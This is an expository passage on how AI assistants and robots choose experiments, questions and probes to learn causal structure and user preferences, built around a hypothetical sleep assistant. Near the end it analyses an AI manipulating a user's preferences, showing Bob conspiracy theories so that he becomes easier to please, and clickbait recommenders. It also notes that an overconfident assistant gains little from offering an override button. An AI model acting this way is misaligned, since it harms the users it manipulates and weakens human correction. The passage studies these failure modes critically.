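The guarantee also depends on the shape of the graph. If there are no hidden common causes, the links that observation leaves undirected have a convenient structure, but links listed by an expert may not have it. Addanki, McGregor and Musco (2020), in *Intervention Efficient Algorithms for Approximate Learning of Causal Graphs*, study arbitrary graphs with hidden common causes. They argue that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a cost below about log n times the minimum, where n is the number of variables, unless a long-standing problem about colouring graphs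 is easier than expected. If the agent can leave up to ε × n² links undirected, which is four links with 20 variables and ε = 0.01, it can direct the rest at about twice the minimum cost of directing them all. The cost is about four times the minimum if the agent starts with a list that includes some false links and asks only which variables influence which.

An agent can also start with a fixed budget and learn as much as it can. *Budgeted Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* by Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2018) returns to the problem of directing as many links as possible, on average, with a fixed number of single-variable interventions. The agent chooses variables one at a time, always picking the one that directs the most further links. Because of diminishing returns, this greedy method directs at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 63% as many links as the best possible choice. It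 did much better in simulations on graphs with ten variables and two interventions, directing 90% of the links, compared with 91.6% for the best possible choice.

In graphs of 20 variables where many pairs had no link, three interventions revealed the direction of more than 90% of the links on average. If all 20 variables are linked to each other, which is probably closer to an assistant's situation, three interventions reveal the direction of only about 71% of the 190 links on average.

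The adaptive method in *From Observation to Orientation* can impose a budget on every round. It also accounts for the burden of observing a variable, which is realistic for people, since filling in a daily mood report takes effort. The method's simulations left such burdens out, but they indicate when choosing experiments carefully is worthwhile. The method typically needed over 40 fewer rounds than random choice in a network with one variable linked to 106 others, but it saved almost none in a network where observation had already settled the direction of most arrows.

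### Burdens that do not add up

All these plans add up a fixed cost per variable, which suits laboratory materials better than people, partly because people get tired. Suppose a user's first locked night in a row costs 1, the second 2 and the third 3. Three locked nights in a row then cost 6, but only 3 if they are spread out. A fixed cost per variable leaves out this effect of the schedule.

The cost of combining interventions can differ from the sum of their separate costs. Giving up coffee and late conversations in the same week may be more than twice as hard as giving up either, but a mood diary kept for one experiment can serve another with no extra work. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2022) discusses similar cases, where two experiments share a set-up at half the cost, or interfere so badly that doing both has an infinite cost.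 The agent then needs a cost for every combination of variables, which means 1,023 costs for ten variables. Parts of the theory still hold if adding an intervention never lowers the total cost, but the usual guarantee for greedy methods does not.

A fixed number for each experiment also doesn't show how long the experiment takes, which depends on the unknown effect. By the earlier estimates, the experiment on late use, which is assigned a "1", could take five months or nearly two years.

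The agent also has to decide whose costs to count. Akbari and colleagues mention a recommender system that earns sponsorship money for recommending certain products. These recommendations have negative costs, so if costs are additive, the optimal plan includes all of them. That may be right for the company's accounts, but the cost assigned to an experiment on a user should be the cost to that user.

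An agent should exclude any intervention a person refuses from the admissible set, the interventions it may consider at all, before it compares costs. Kocaoglu and colleagues instead suggest a "pretty high" cost for their example of forcing a random group of people to smoke. With any finite cost, a large enough saving elsewhere would justify the experiment.

### Paying for one answer

Suppose the assistant only needs to know whether limiting late-night use would lengthen sleep. It can lock itself on random nights, at a cost of 1, and see whether sleep changes. Two causal orders may remain possible afterwards, but the answer is the same under both. The test also works if there are hidden common causes, because the locked nights are chosen at random.

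This causal query, the causal question that a decision depends on, is simple to answer because the assistant can easily set the relevant cause. When the cause is hard to set, a different intervention may give the answer. Suppose the assistant wants to know how sleep affects mood, and already knows that late use affects mood only by affecting sleep. Two unrecorded factors are also present: night shifts affect both late use and sleep, and loneliness affects both late use and mood. Sleep and mood are then related in the log partly because loneliness affects mood directly and sleep through late use. Comparing days with equal late use doesn't solve this, because night shifts and loneliness both cause late use and so become related among those days.

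If a coin flip decides whether late use is blocked, neither hidden cause can create a false relation between sleep and mood. The assistant can compare mood after long and short sleep, separately for nights when late use was blocked and nights when it was allowed. It learns the effect of sleep at a cost of 1 instead of 8, without controlling anybody's sleep.

Akbari and colleagues solve the general version of this problem, in which the agent knows the graph, including where hidden common causes act, and wants the cheapest interventions that make one effect identifiable. Structures called hedges prevent identification. In the simplest case, with one outcome, a hedge is a group of variables that includes the outcome, in which hidden common causes connect all the members and every other member influences the outcome, either directly or through other members. Intervening on any member other than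 the outcome breaks the hedge, so the agent needs the cheapest set of interventions that breaks every hedge.

The assistant's example has one hedge, made up of all three variables, so setting either late use or sleep is enough. If chronic pain affected both sleep and mood, those two variables would form another hedge, and the assistant would have to set sleep.

Finding the cheapest set is NP-complete, and under a standard assumption no polynomial-time method can guarantee a cost within less than a logarithmic factor of the minimum. A graph can also have exponentially many hedges. The exact algorithm avoids listing them all by finding one at a time and solving the problem for those found so far, until its solution breaks every hedge in the graph. In simulations on random graphs, the algorithm often needed to find only a few hedges, and faster approximate methods usually came very close to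 the minimum cost.

### Narrowing the range of answers

Sometimes no practical experiment can determine the answer exactly, but a rough answer may be enough. Even without assumptions about hidden common causes, the assistant's log puts bounds on how often the user would be low if the assistant were always locked. The user stayed off the assistant and was low on 16 of the 200 days, and a lock would not have changed those days. Nobody knows how the user would have felt with a lock on the 100 days with late use. The user could have been low on none or all of those days, so the answer must lie between 16/200 = 8% and 116/200 = 58%.

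Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, choose experiments that narrow such a range. Before running an experiment, the agent considers every result it could have and finds the one that would leave the range widest. The experiment's "potency" is the reduction it guarantees:

potency = width of the range now − greatest width that could remain afterwards

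The agent then looks for the set of experiments with the highest potency within its budget. This problem is also NP-hard, and the best single experiment may not belong to the best pair. Maringgele and Etesami illustrate this with survey data on 5,833 people, asking how much physical activity changes the probability of not having diabetes. Under their assumed graph, the data are consistent with any effect from −0.445 to 0.419, a width of 0.864.

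| Budget | Best choice | Guaranteed reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out how many people would get diabetes only if they were active | 0.44 |
| 2 | Make people active and measure diabetes | 0.50 |
| 3 | Combine the first option with making people inactive | 0.78 |

The first option stands for an assumption that an analyst could defend from other knowledge. It can't be run as an ordinary trial, because nobody can be both active and inactive at once. If the number turned out to be zero, the range would shrink to between 0.074 and 0.419, which would be enough to show that activity helps. The example assigns the same cost to making people inactive as to making them active. If inactivity does cause diabetes, that cost is far too low given the harm to the people made inactive.

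Calculating the potency of every candidate takes a long time, so Maringgele and Etesami first remove useless experiments using only the graph. One rule removes experiments whose results can be calculated from existing observations. The other removes experiments that, by setting variables, stop the hidden influences relevant to the query from affecting the outcomes. Together, the rules removed an average of 74.3% of candidates on random graphs and 63.4% on 11 benchmark networks.

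On 26 small graphs, applying the rules took about six milliseconds per graph and cut the candidate experiments from 152 to 48. Evaluating all 152 took at least 7.4 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for the remaining 48. The rule about existing observations also has an ethical use, because it identifies experiments that would burden people needlessly. But the rules miss some useless experiments, and an experiment that the second rule removes can still be useful in combination with others.

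Even ideal experiments may leave a wide range of possible answers. Maringgele and Etesami give an example about the share of people who would have a good outcome with a treatment and a bad one without it. Observation puts this share between 0% and 60%. Trials of both treatment and no treatment guarantee only that the remaining range is at most 40 percentage points wide. An assistant estimating what share of its users a lock would help faces the same difficulty.

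### Expected information gain

The last two methods assume that the agent already knows the causal graph. Bayesian experimental design drops this assumption. The agent assigns a probability to every causal model it considers possible, and updates these probabilities after each experiment. Most such methods choose the experiments that should reveal the most about the whole model. Zhang, Dong and Huan (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, choose those that should reveal the most about one query. They maximize the expected information gain:

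EIG(π) = E[ log ( p(z | h) / p(z) ) ]

Here z is the answer to the query, and π is the policy for choosing each experiment based on earlier results. The history h contains all the experiments and their results, p(z) is the probability of the answer before the experiments, and p(z | h) is its probability after them. E is the average over the possible models, results and answers. With base-2 logarithms, the gain is in bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

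For the assistant, late use comes before sleep in three of the six orders, so the probability that locking lengthens sleep starts at p = 1/2. Locking the assistant at random raises the probability of the true answer to 1, a gain of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The gains below assume ideal data and no hidden common causes.

| Variable set | Cost | Bits about the whole order | Bits about whether locking lengthens sleep | Bits about whether more sleep improves mood |
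|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late use | 1 | 1.92 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sleep | 8 | 1.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Mood | Infinite | 1.92 | 0.33 | 1 |

An agent whose only goal was to learn the whole order would have no reason besides cost to prefer one of these experiments over another. Setting sleep is as informative as setting late use for the question about locking, but it costs eight times as much. Setting late use helps answer the question about sleep and mood only if late use turns out to be the middle variable.

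Zhang and colleagues also plan whole sequences of experiments, because an experiment that reveals little on its own can make a later one more informative. They train a neural network on simulated experiments so that it can choose each real one almost immediately. Their method outperformed existing ones on artificial causal models and partly artificial gene networks, particularly when the budget was small and the mechanisms were complex.

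The exact gain is usually too hard to calculate, so the network maximizes a lower bound on it. Training could therefore favour experiments whose results are easy to model over more informative ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot completely rule this out, though the bound never overstates the gain.

### When to stop experimenting

Information gain doesn't depend on what the answer is for. One bit about the user's sleep counts as much as one bit about their favourite colour, and the formula contains no costs. To decide whether an experiment is worthwhile, the agent needs the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a later decision from learning the result, before subtracting the experiment's cost:

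value of information = E over results r of [ max over actions a of E(utility of a | r) ] − max over actions a of E(utility of a)

The agent should experiment if some plan's value exceeds its expected cost, and otherwise stop and act on what it knows.

Suppose the user will adopt at most one of two permanent changes, locking the assistant every night or following a programme that ensures full sleep. Either change would impose a burden equal to 10 percentage points of low-mood days, and the experiments would impose burdens of 1 and 8 points. On average across the six equally likely orders, locking reduces low-mood days by 8 points and the sleep programme by 9.5. Both reductions are smaller than the 10-point burden, so without an experiment the user should change nothing.

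The assistant can first lock itself on random nights. The table shows the best decision after each result, based on the forecasts for the six orders from the first section.

| Result | Probability | Best decision | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep and mood both change | 1/3 | Lock | 19 − 10 = 9 |
| Only mood changes | 1/6 | Sleep programme | 21 − 10 = 11 |
| Only sleep changes | 1/6 | No change | 0 |
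| Neither changes | 1/3 | Sleep programme | 10.5 − 10 = 0.5 |

The experiment's value is 1/3 × 9 + 1/6 × 11 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 5, well above its cost of 1.

The assistant then decides whether to test sleep as well. If sleep and mood both changed, the test could reveal the full order, but locking would be best whatever that order is, so the test is worth nothing. If neither changed, the sleep programme is equally likely to have a net benefit of 11 or a net loss of 10. Finding out which would raise the expected net benefit by 5, from 0.5 to 5.5, but the test costs 8, so the assistant should stop.

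This plan has an expected net benefit of 5 − 1 = 4. Always learning the full order would lead to better decisions, worth 6.67 on average, but the adaptive design costs 6.33, which leaves 0.33. The fixed plan costs 9 and would leave the user worse off than no experiment.

The test would be less valuable with real data, because a finite number of nights leaves some doubt about the result. The agent also has to evaluate whole plans, not just the next experiment, since two experiments can be worthwhile together even if neither is alone. The calculation also needs a reward function, and an assistant that overestimates how much its user minds low moods will experiment too much. Asking the user how much they would miss the late conversations may be more useful than another month of locked nights.

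The benefits and burdens can also go to different people. If the result would help a million users, its value is a million times as large as if it helped one, but the burden still falls only on the participants. The rule could then approve a very harsh experiment on a few people. It also approves lasting harm to a participant if the expected benefit is large enough. The agent should therefore use the rule only to choose among experiments that are already permissible.

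### Acting well without learning the graph

So far, experimenting and acting have been separate stages, but an assistant often does both at once, because each night of an experiment also matters to the user. Bandit problems, like the slot-machine choices described earlier, model this situation. Regret now means the total reward the agent loses over all rounds compared with always picking the best action. In a causal bandit, an action sets some variables in a causal graph, and the reward is another variable in the graph.

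*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) proves that identifying the direct causes of the reward can conflict with keeping regret low. In the paper's setting, an agent can fix the values of up to m of n variables in each round, and doesn't know which k of them directly cause the reward. Finding the direct causes first and then experimenting only with those is a natural strategy, because setting them all to their best values is an optimal action if there are no hidden common causes and the agent can set enough variables at once.

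In their main example, m = k and every variable is off unless something turns it on. When all k direct causes are on, they turn on everything else, and the average reward is 1. Any other action gets 0 on average. An assistant might face something similar if a good day required both an early dinner and a locked phone, and those two together led to exercise, a tidy kitchen and a full night's sleep. Once the assistant finds the right combination, every day is good, but every variable is also on, so it cannot tell which ones matter. To find out, it would have to try other combinations and give the user some bad days.

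By the theorem, if the probability of misidentifying the direct causes after T rounds falls as fast as exp(−T^α), regret must grow at least in proportion to T^α. Trying all actions equally often achieves α = 1, but the agent then keeps losing reward at a constant rate.

The conflict is milder than the paper's title suggests. T^α is minus the logarithm of the error probability, so the loss grows only with the logarithm of the certainty the agent demands. An agent that accepts a 1% risk of error can try all the actions equally for a limited time and then always choose the one that did best, so its loss from experimenting stops when the trials end. With 20 yes-or-no variables and two direct causes, however, there are 190 × 4 = 760 actions that set two variables, so trying each once would take more than two years of daily experiments.

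Shahverdikondori and colleagues also point out that their example is deliberately extreme. If every variable sometimes changes by chance, the agent sees different combinations even while it takes the best action, so it learns about the direct causes without having to try worse actions. People's lives are irregular enough that this will often happen.

Their other results apply more widely. For any graph without hidden common causes, if the agent can set at least k variables at once, the worst-case regret of every method is at least proportional to

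√( T × max[ (ℓ − 1)^k × C(n, k) / C(m, k), ℓ^k ] )

where ℓ is the number of values each variable can take, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, two direct causes and two variables set at a time, this is √(190T). For an agent that knew the direct causes, only four actions would matter, and the corresponding figure would be √(4T), about one seventh as much. The bound holds even if the agent knows all the arrows among the variables other than the reward, so in the worst case that knowledge doesn't help. Shahverdikondori and colleagues designed algorithms that come close to the bound without trying to recover the graph or the direct causes. In their experiments, these algorithms reduced regret by up to a factor of 20 compared with existing methods.

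These results apply to a single reward in an environment that never changes. An assistant that has learned only that locking works best may have to experiment again if the user's life changes or the user begins to care more about concentration than mood. With the causal graph, it could often work out the best action without new experiments. Richens and Everitt's result about robust agents supports the same point for changes in the environment.

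The stopping rule can account for future tasks by adding up the value of an answer for every decision that may depend on it. In the example above, when neither sleep nor mood responded to the lock, testing sleep was worth 5 and cost 8. If there is a probability p that a second decision of the same size will depend on the same answer, the test is worth 5 + 5p. This exceeds its cost if p is above 60%, provided the answer is still true when the second decision comes up.

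## Asking people and probing their reactions

An assistant needs to know some things about its user, such as what they want or whether they are paying attention. Asking or probing is a better way to learn this than running a trial for months. Probing means acting in a way that makes the user's reaction informative. A question can also uncover factors missing from the log. If the sleep assistant asks whether its user works night shifts, the answer may reveal a hidden common cause that would otherwise take several experiments to detect.

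### Probing a driver

Suppose a self-driving car needs to move into a lane where another car is driving. As long as it stays in its own lane, it can't tell whether the other driver is attentive or distracted, because both behave alike. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a car that nudges towards the other lane to see what the driver does. An attentive driver would react to the nudge, but a distracted one might not notice it.

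The car has a belief b(φ), which is a probability for each internal state φ that the driver might be in, here attentive or distracted. When the car takes an action u_R and the driver responds with u_H, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(φ) ∝ b(φ) × P(u_H | x, u_R, φ)

Here x stands for the positions and speeds of the cars. To predict responses, the car assumes that drivers maximize a reward function of their own, and that worse actions are exponentially less likely. Sadigh and colleagues learned a general driver's reward function from demonstrations, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to model a distracted driver. The car chooses the actions with the highest expected value of

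H(b) − H(new b) + λ × r_goal

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first two terms are the information gained, and r_goal scores the driving itself, including safety. The weight λ, which Sadigh and colleagues set by trial and error, determines how much driving performance the car gives up for information. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, puts λ on the information term instead, so a larger λ there means more probing.

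As a hypothetical example, suppose the car thinks the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and that a nudge makes 90% of attentive drivers brake but only 20% of distracted ones. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive rises to 82%. If not, it falls to 11%. On average, the nudge yields 0.40 bits of information about the driver's state. If nudging lowers r_goal by 0.2, the car will nudge when λ is 1 but not when λ is 3. Once the car is 95% sure that the driver is attentive, the same nudge yields only 0.09 bits, so the car stops probing even when λ is 1.

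Eight people tested the car in a driving simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or edged into an intersection. It identified whether they were attentive or distracted more accurately than a car that only watched. It also braked less in front of distracted drivers and moved back out of their way.

The study was small and did not test whether drivers would accept such treatment. A more serious problem on real roads is that the probe is most dangerous for the distracted drivers it is meant to detect, because they may not see the car coming. As with harmful experiments, it would be safer to exclude dangerous probes from the admissible set than to rely on λ to prevent them.

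### Probing while helping

A probe can be gentler if it is also useful. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, studied a robot and a person who take turns preparing a meal. Only the person knows which of 30 recipes they are making, and many recipes start the same way. The robot steers towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. The score of a state s is the total disagreement between goals:

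M(s) = Σ over pairs of goals i, j of D(π_i, π_j)

where π_i is the predicted distribution of the person's next action if their goal is i, and D measures how much two distributions differ.

The robot looks four moves ahead and favours steps that are useful for many recipes, such as fetching a spoon. As these general steps run out, the person has to do something specific to their recipe. For example, once the ingredients that salad and stew share are on the table, the person puts the kale either in the bowl or in the pan.

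Maximizing information gain scores an action by how much the robot expects it to change its current belief, so a robot with a mistaken belief may look for the wrong evidence. Disagreement between goals, by contrast, does not depend on what the robot currently believes. This difference is smaller in the cooking task, where the robot approximates disagreement by comparing the goals suggested by past actions with those suggested by possible future actions.

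Ghose and colleagues ran three simulated trials for each recipe. Without mistakes, a meal took 18.7 steps on average.

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Helping with the recipe that seems most likely | 11.0 |

The large gap between the first two rows probably has more than one cause. The information-gain robot was also rewarded for actions that fitted the most likely recipe, so it tended to commit to a recipe early and fetch unsuitable ingredients, such as an onion for a smoothie. The best robot favoured actions that fitted many recipes. When Ghose and colleagues removed this preference, the robot became much worse at predicting the goal, so the preference may account for much of its advantage.

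The people in these trials were simulated, except in two demonstrations where a researcher cooked with a real robot arm. The method also assumes that people make no mistakes, never change their minds and have a goal on the robot's list. Its main idea could still suit the sleep assistant. If someone opens the assistant at midnight with a question, it can answer briefly, which helps whether they want information or company. Whether they then leave or keep talking would suggest which they came for.

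The same approach works on opponents. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot shows itself so that the hider flees towards a junction, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. It caught a hider steered by a researcher in 27 steps on average, compared with 51 for a robot that only chased and 66 for one that explored at random. Since the method works on someone who is hiding their goal, it would also work on a user who prefers to keep theirs private.

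### Questions that people can answer

When an agent asks a question, the person at least knows that it is trying to learn something, and can decline to answer. Robots often ask by showing two ways of doing a task and letting the person pick one. A popular method, volume removal, chooses questions much as Amin and Singh's learner chose environments, to rule out as many reward functions as possible. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that this can lead to useless questions. A robot that doesn't know how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, would divide the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. They also prove that a question with two identical options gets the method's highest possible score. Amin and Singh's learner avoided this problem only because its simulated people never chose wrongly.

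Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which they write as a difference:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

The second term is the uncertainty about the person's answer that would remain if the robot already knew their reward function. If the two options are identical, the robot cannot predict the answer, so the first term is 1 bit. The person can only guess, so knowing the reward function would not help the robot predict the answer, and the second term is also 1 bit. The gain is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

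Suppose the sleep assistant wants to know whether its user prefers an early or a late cut-off, and considers both equally likely. It could offer a choice between 11:28 and 11:32. If the user picks the option that fits their preference 55% of the time, the answer provides 0.007 bits of information. If the assistant offers 10:30 and 12:30 instead, and the user picks the fitting option 95% of the time, the answer provides 0.71 bits. Even 98 questions of the first kind would provide less information than one of the second.

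In user studies, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 people answered questions about a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method for each task, without knowing which method had produced them. The participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from these questions.

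The robot can also subtract a penalty from the value of each question, and stop when even the best question's penalty exceeds its value. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for information minus penalty, even though the robot evaluates only the next question, because these questions, unlike some causal experiments, always have diminishing returns. Someone still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits of information a minute of the user's time is worth.

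Questions also affect what people think a robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question it can ask is a choice between a low path that ends at the stack and a high path that does not. This question makes the user think the robot still doesn't know where to stack the dishes.

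Habibian and colleagues compared a robot that chose questions only to maximize information with one whose questions were also meant to show what it had learned. Ten people taught both robots three tasks, answering eight questions each time. They rated the first robot's questions as harder to answer, less focused and less revealing about its progress. Their ratings of the two robots' final behaviour did not differ significantly, though a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate difference.

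In a second study, also with ten people, the researchers made it impossible for either robot to learn which cup to pick up. Users of the second robot noticed this. Users of the first were unsure whether it had learned any of their three preferences, although it had learned two. This matters because users may have to decide when an assistant is ready to act on its own.

### Asking about things that have not happened

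An agent can ask about behaviour that would be too dangerous to try. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe a method called ReQueST, which starts with a model of how the environment works. The agent uses this model to generate imaginary behaviour, and the user scores each step. The agent learns a reward function from the scores, and only then starts to act. It generates four kinds of behaviour:

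- Behaviour whose reward it is most uncertain about.
- Behaviour it expects to score highly, which exposes cases where it has learned to reward the wrong thing.
- Behaviour it expects to score badly, which teaches it about unsafe states.
- Behaviour unlike anything it has asked about before.

In one test, agents had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. During training they started near the goal and far from the trap, so agents that learned from their own attempts found the goal without discovering the trap. When these agents later started near the trap, they fell into it 70% to 90% of the time. The agent trained with ReQueST had asked about imaginary visits to the trap and learned to avoid it completely, though it reached the goal in only about 60% to 80% of attempts.

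These tests used simulated users, and the method needs an accurate model of the environment. For the sleep assistant, that model would include the causal graph it is trying to learn. The user can say how they would feel about having fewer low days and no late conversations, but may not know whether a lock would lead to that outcome.

Hypothetical questions can still show whether an experiment is worth running. With a nightly lock, the user is forecast to be low on 16%, 25% or 35% of days, depending on which of the six causal orders is correct. The assistant can ask whether the user would accept the lock if it meant being low on only 16% of days. If the user says no, an experiment on locking could not change that decision, so the assistant can skip the experiment.

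### When to ask, act or wait

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an agent that helps a person without knowing exactly what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define it as a game in which a person and a robot take turns and share a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ is the person's goal. Only the person knows θ. The robot has a belief about it, which it updates after each of the person's actions. The two players together try to maximize the expected total reward:

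E[ Σ over times t of γ^t × R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The robot has no goal of its own that competes with the person's. Gathering information has no separate weight like λ, because information matters only when it leads to better help. The robot treats a question like any other action, with drawbacks and an expected benefit.

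Suppose it is half past eleven, and the sleep assistant thinks there is a probability p that its user would like it to lock itself now. A welcome lock is worth 10 points, an unwelcome one −20, and doing nothing 0. Asking costs 1 point for the interruption. If the user always answers correctly, the expected values are:

Lock: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Ask, and lock if the answer is yes: 10p − 1

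Wait: 0

The table shows the best choice for each value of p, and how that choice changes if the user's answer is right only 80% of the time.

| Reliability of the answer | Wait | Ask | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | p below 10% | 10% to 95% | p above 95% |
| Right 80% of the time | p below 42% | 42% to 83% | p above 83% |

The assistant should ask when it is unsure, a mistake would be serious, and the answer is likely to be reliable. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, a mistake that one question would have prevented. The assistant can also learn by waiting, without asking. If the user is likely to say goodnight within a few minutes, the assistant has little reason to interrupt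 them.

The same calculation favours letting the user overrule the assistant. When p is 70%, locking outright is worth 1 point. Locking with a cancel button is worth 7 if the user presses it exactly when the lock is unwelcome. Dragan reports a similar result, that robots have a positive incentive to accept an order to shut down if they treat it as information about what people want. But the assistant's incentive to let the user overrule it shrinks as it becomes more certain. At 99%, the button adds only 0.2 points, so an overconfident assistant would see little reason to offer it.

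Solving an assistance game exactly is usually impractical, because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Simpler methods can fail badly. In an example by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will place one more each. One possible target shape needs both blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if they were building alone. Somebody who wants the first shape would then always place a block at the side, and somebody who wants the second would do so half the time. If the first shape had probability b, seeing a block at the side raises this to

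2b / (1 + b)

If b is 20%, the new probability is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes sure that they want the second shape. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the first shape cannot get it.

A "pragmatic" robot assumes that people choose their actions partly to be understood. It reasons that a person who wanted the second shape would put the block on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find an optimal strategy whenever the person can signal every goal without doing any worse at the task. They did not test this with people. If someone who wants the second shape puts a block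 at the side without thinking about signals, the pragmatic robot will build the wrong shape, while the literal robot might have built the right one. If the robot can talk, it is simpler to ask which shape the person wants.

### How far to trust the answers

People act differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Dragan compares an expert, who does a task as well as possible, with a teacher, who tries to make the goal clear. If two places on a map are equally rewarding, the expert goes straight to the nearer one, and the robot may never learn about the other, while the teacher visits both. A robot that mistakes the teacher for an expert would wrongly conclude that the detour is part of the task. The sleep assistant could make a similar mistake if its user went to bed early for a week to show it their goal.

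Answers can also depend on wording. A user might agree to "help with getting to bed" but not to "a refusal to talk after eleven", although both phrases describe the same lock. The assistant can ask the question both ways on different days. If the answers conflict, it should treat each as weak evidence.

People may also find it hard to say what they want. Ellis and Huang asked 267 people to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and their bonus could depend on how well the agent chose. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from a person's earlier choices, and 71% from their instructions. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as well as it did from the instructions.

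The problem was largely in how people wrote the instructions, because instructions written by an AI model for the same task were about as useful as the choice data. Results also varied between participants. Choices worked better for about half of them, instructions for a quarter, and the two were equally good for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

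This is only a mild argument against asking. The difference of three percentage points is less than half a choice out of 13. The participants also wrote general instructions once, without any follow-up, whereas an agent can ask about whatever is still unclear.

The study also measured success by how well each agent predicted later choices, which is reasonable for lotteries but not for habits that people want to change. Suppose the sleep assistant's user writes "stop me at eleven" and then stays up until one on most nights. Past behaviour would predict the next night better than the instruction, but it may be a worse guide to what the user wants. This conflict is a reason to ask again, preferably in the daytime, when the user is neither tired nor in the middle of a conversation.

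## When the experiment changes the person

An experiment can change what a person wants as well as reveal it. Suppose the sleep assistant locks itself on random nights for five months and finds that a lock cuts the share of low-mood days by 19 percentage points. Before the trial, the user said that losing their late conversations would be as bad as a 25-point increase in that share. After five months they are out of the habit and put the loss at only 10 points. The assistant should keep the lock according to the later answer but not the earlier one.

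Both answers may be accurate. Carry-over between the periods of a trial makes them harder to compare, but here the trial has changed the standard by which the user judges the result. The user has influenceable preferences, meaning preferences the agent's actions can change.

People's judgements also drift for other reasons. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 57 scientists to rate research ideas in two rounds, and ratings of the same idea rose by 0.61 points. So a change in someone's judgement after an agent acts doesn't prove that the agent caused it. The assistant would also need to know how the user's preferences would have changed without the lock, perhaps by looking at similar users who never had one.

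### A model in which wants can change

Most alignment methods give a person one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. In their model, the world is in a state s and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which covers everything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action a can change both, with probabilities

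T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the next state and cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good by one and bad by another. An agent with policy π influences the person if their cognitive states over the H steps of the task develop differently from how they would have developed if the agent had done nothing:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | do nothing)

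By this definition a good teacher influences a student, so influence is not always harmful.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then stops, he returns to his earlier views. His rewards per step are as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
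| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's rewards, each judged by his views at that moment. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because Bob hates the first step and loves the other two. Over H steps the totals are 10H and 100H − 200, so showing conspiracy theories scores higher whenever H is at least three. The system gains by changing Bob's views so that he is easier to please. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have much the same objective, since each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment.

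They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, where the agent can permanently switch the person from the first to the second. If the person's long-run average reward could be higher after the switch, an agent that plans far enough ahead will make the switch.

Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. It removes the incentive to influence Bob, because his first reaction is very negative, but it can create other incentives. Clickbait gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead chooses it when one that plans further might not.

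### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts. The table shows each one applied to Bob over three steps, starting from his original views.

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Choice for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Influence | Rewards making people easier to please |
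| Final | The person's at the end, for all steps | Influence | Ignores everything the earlier person wanted |
| Initial | The person's at the start, for all steps | Do nothing | Can hold people to wants they have outgrown |
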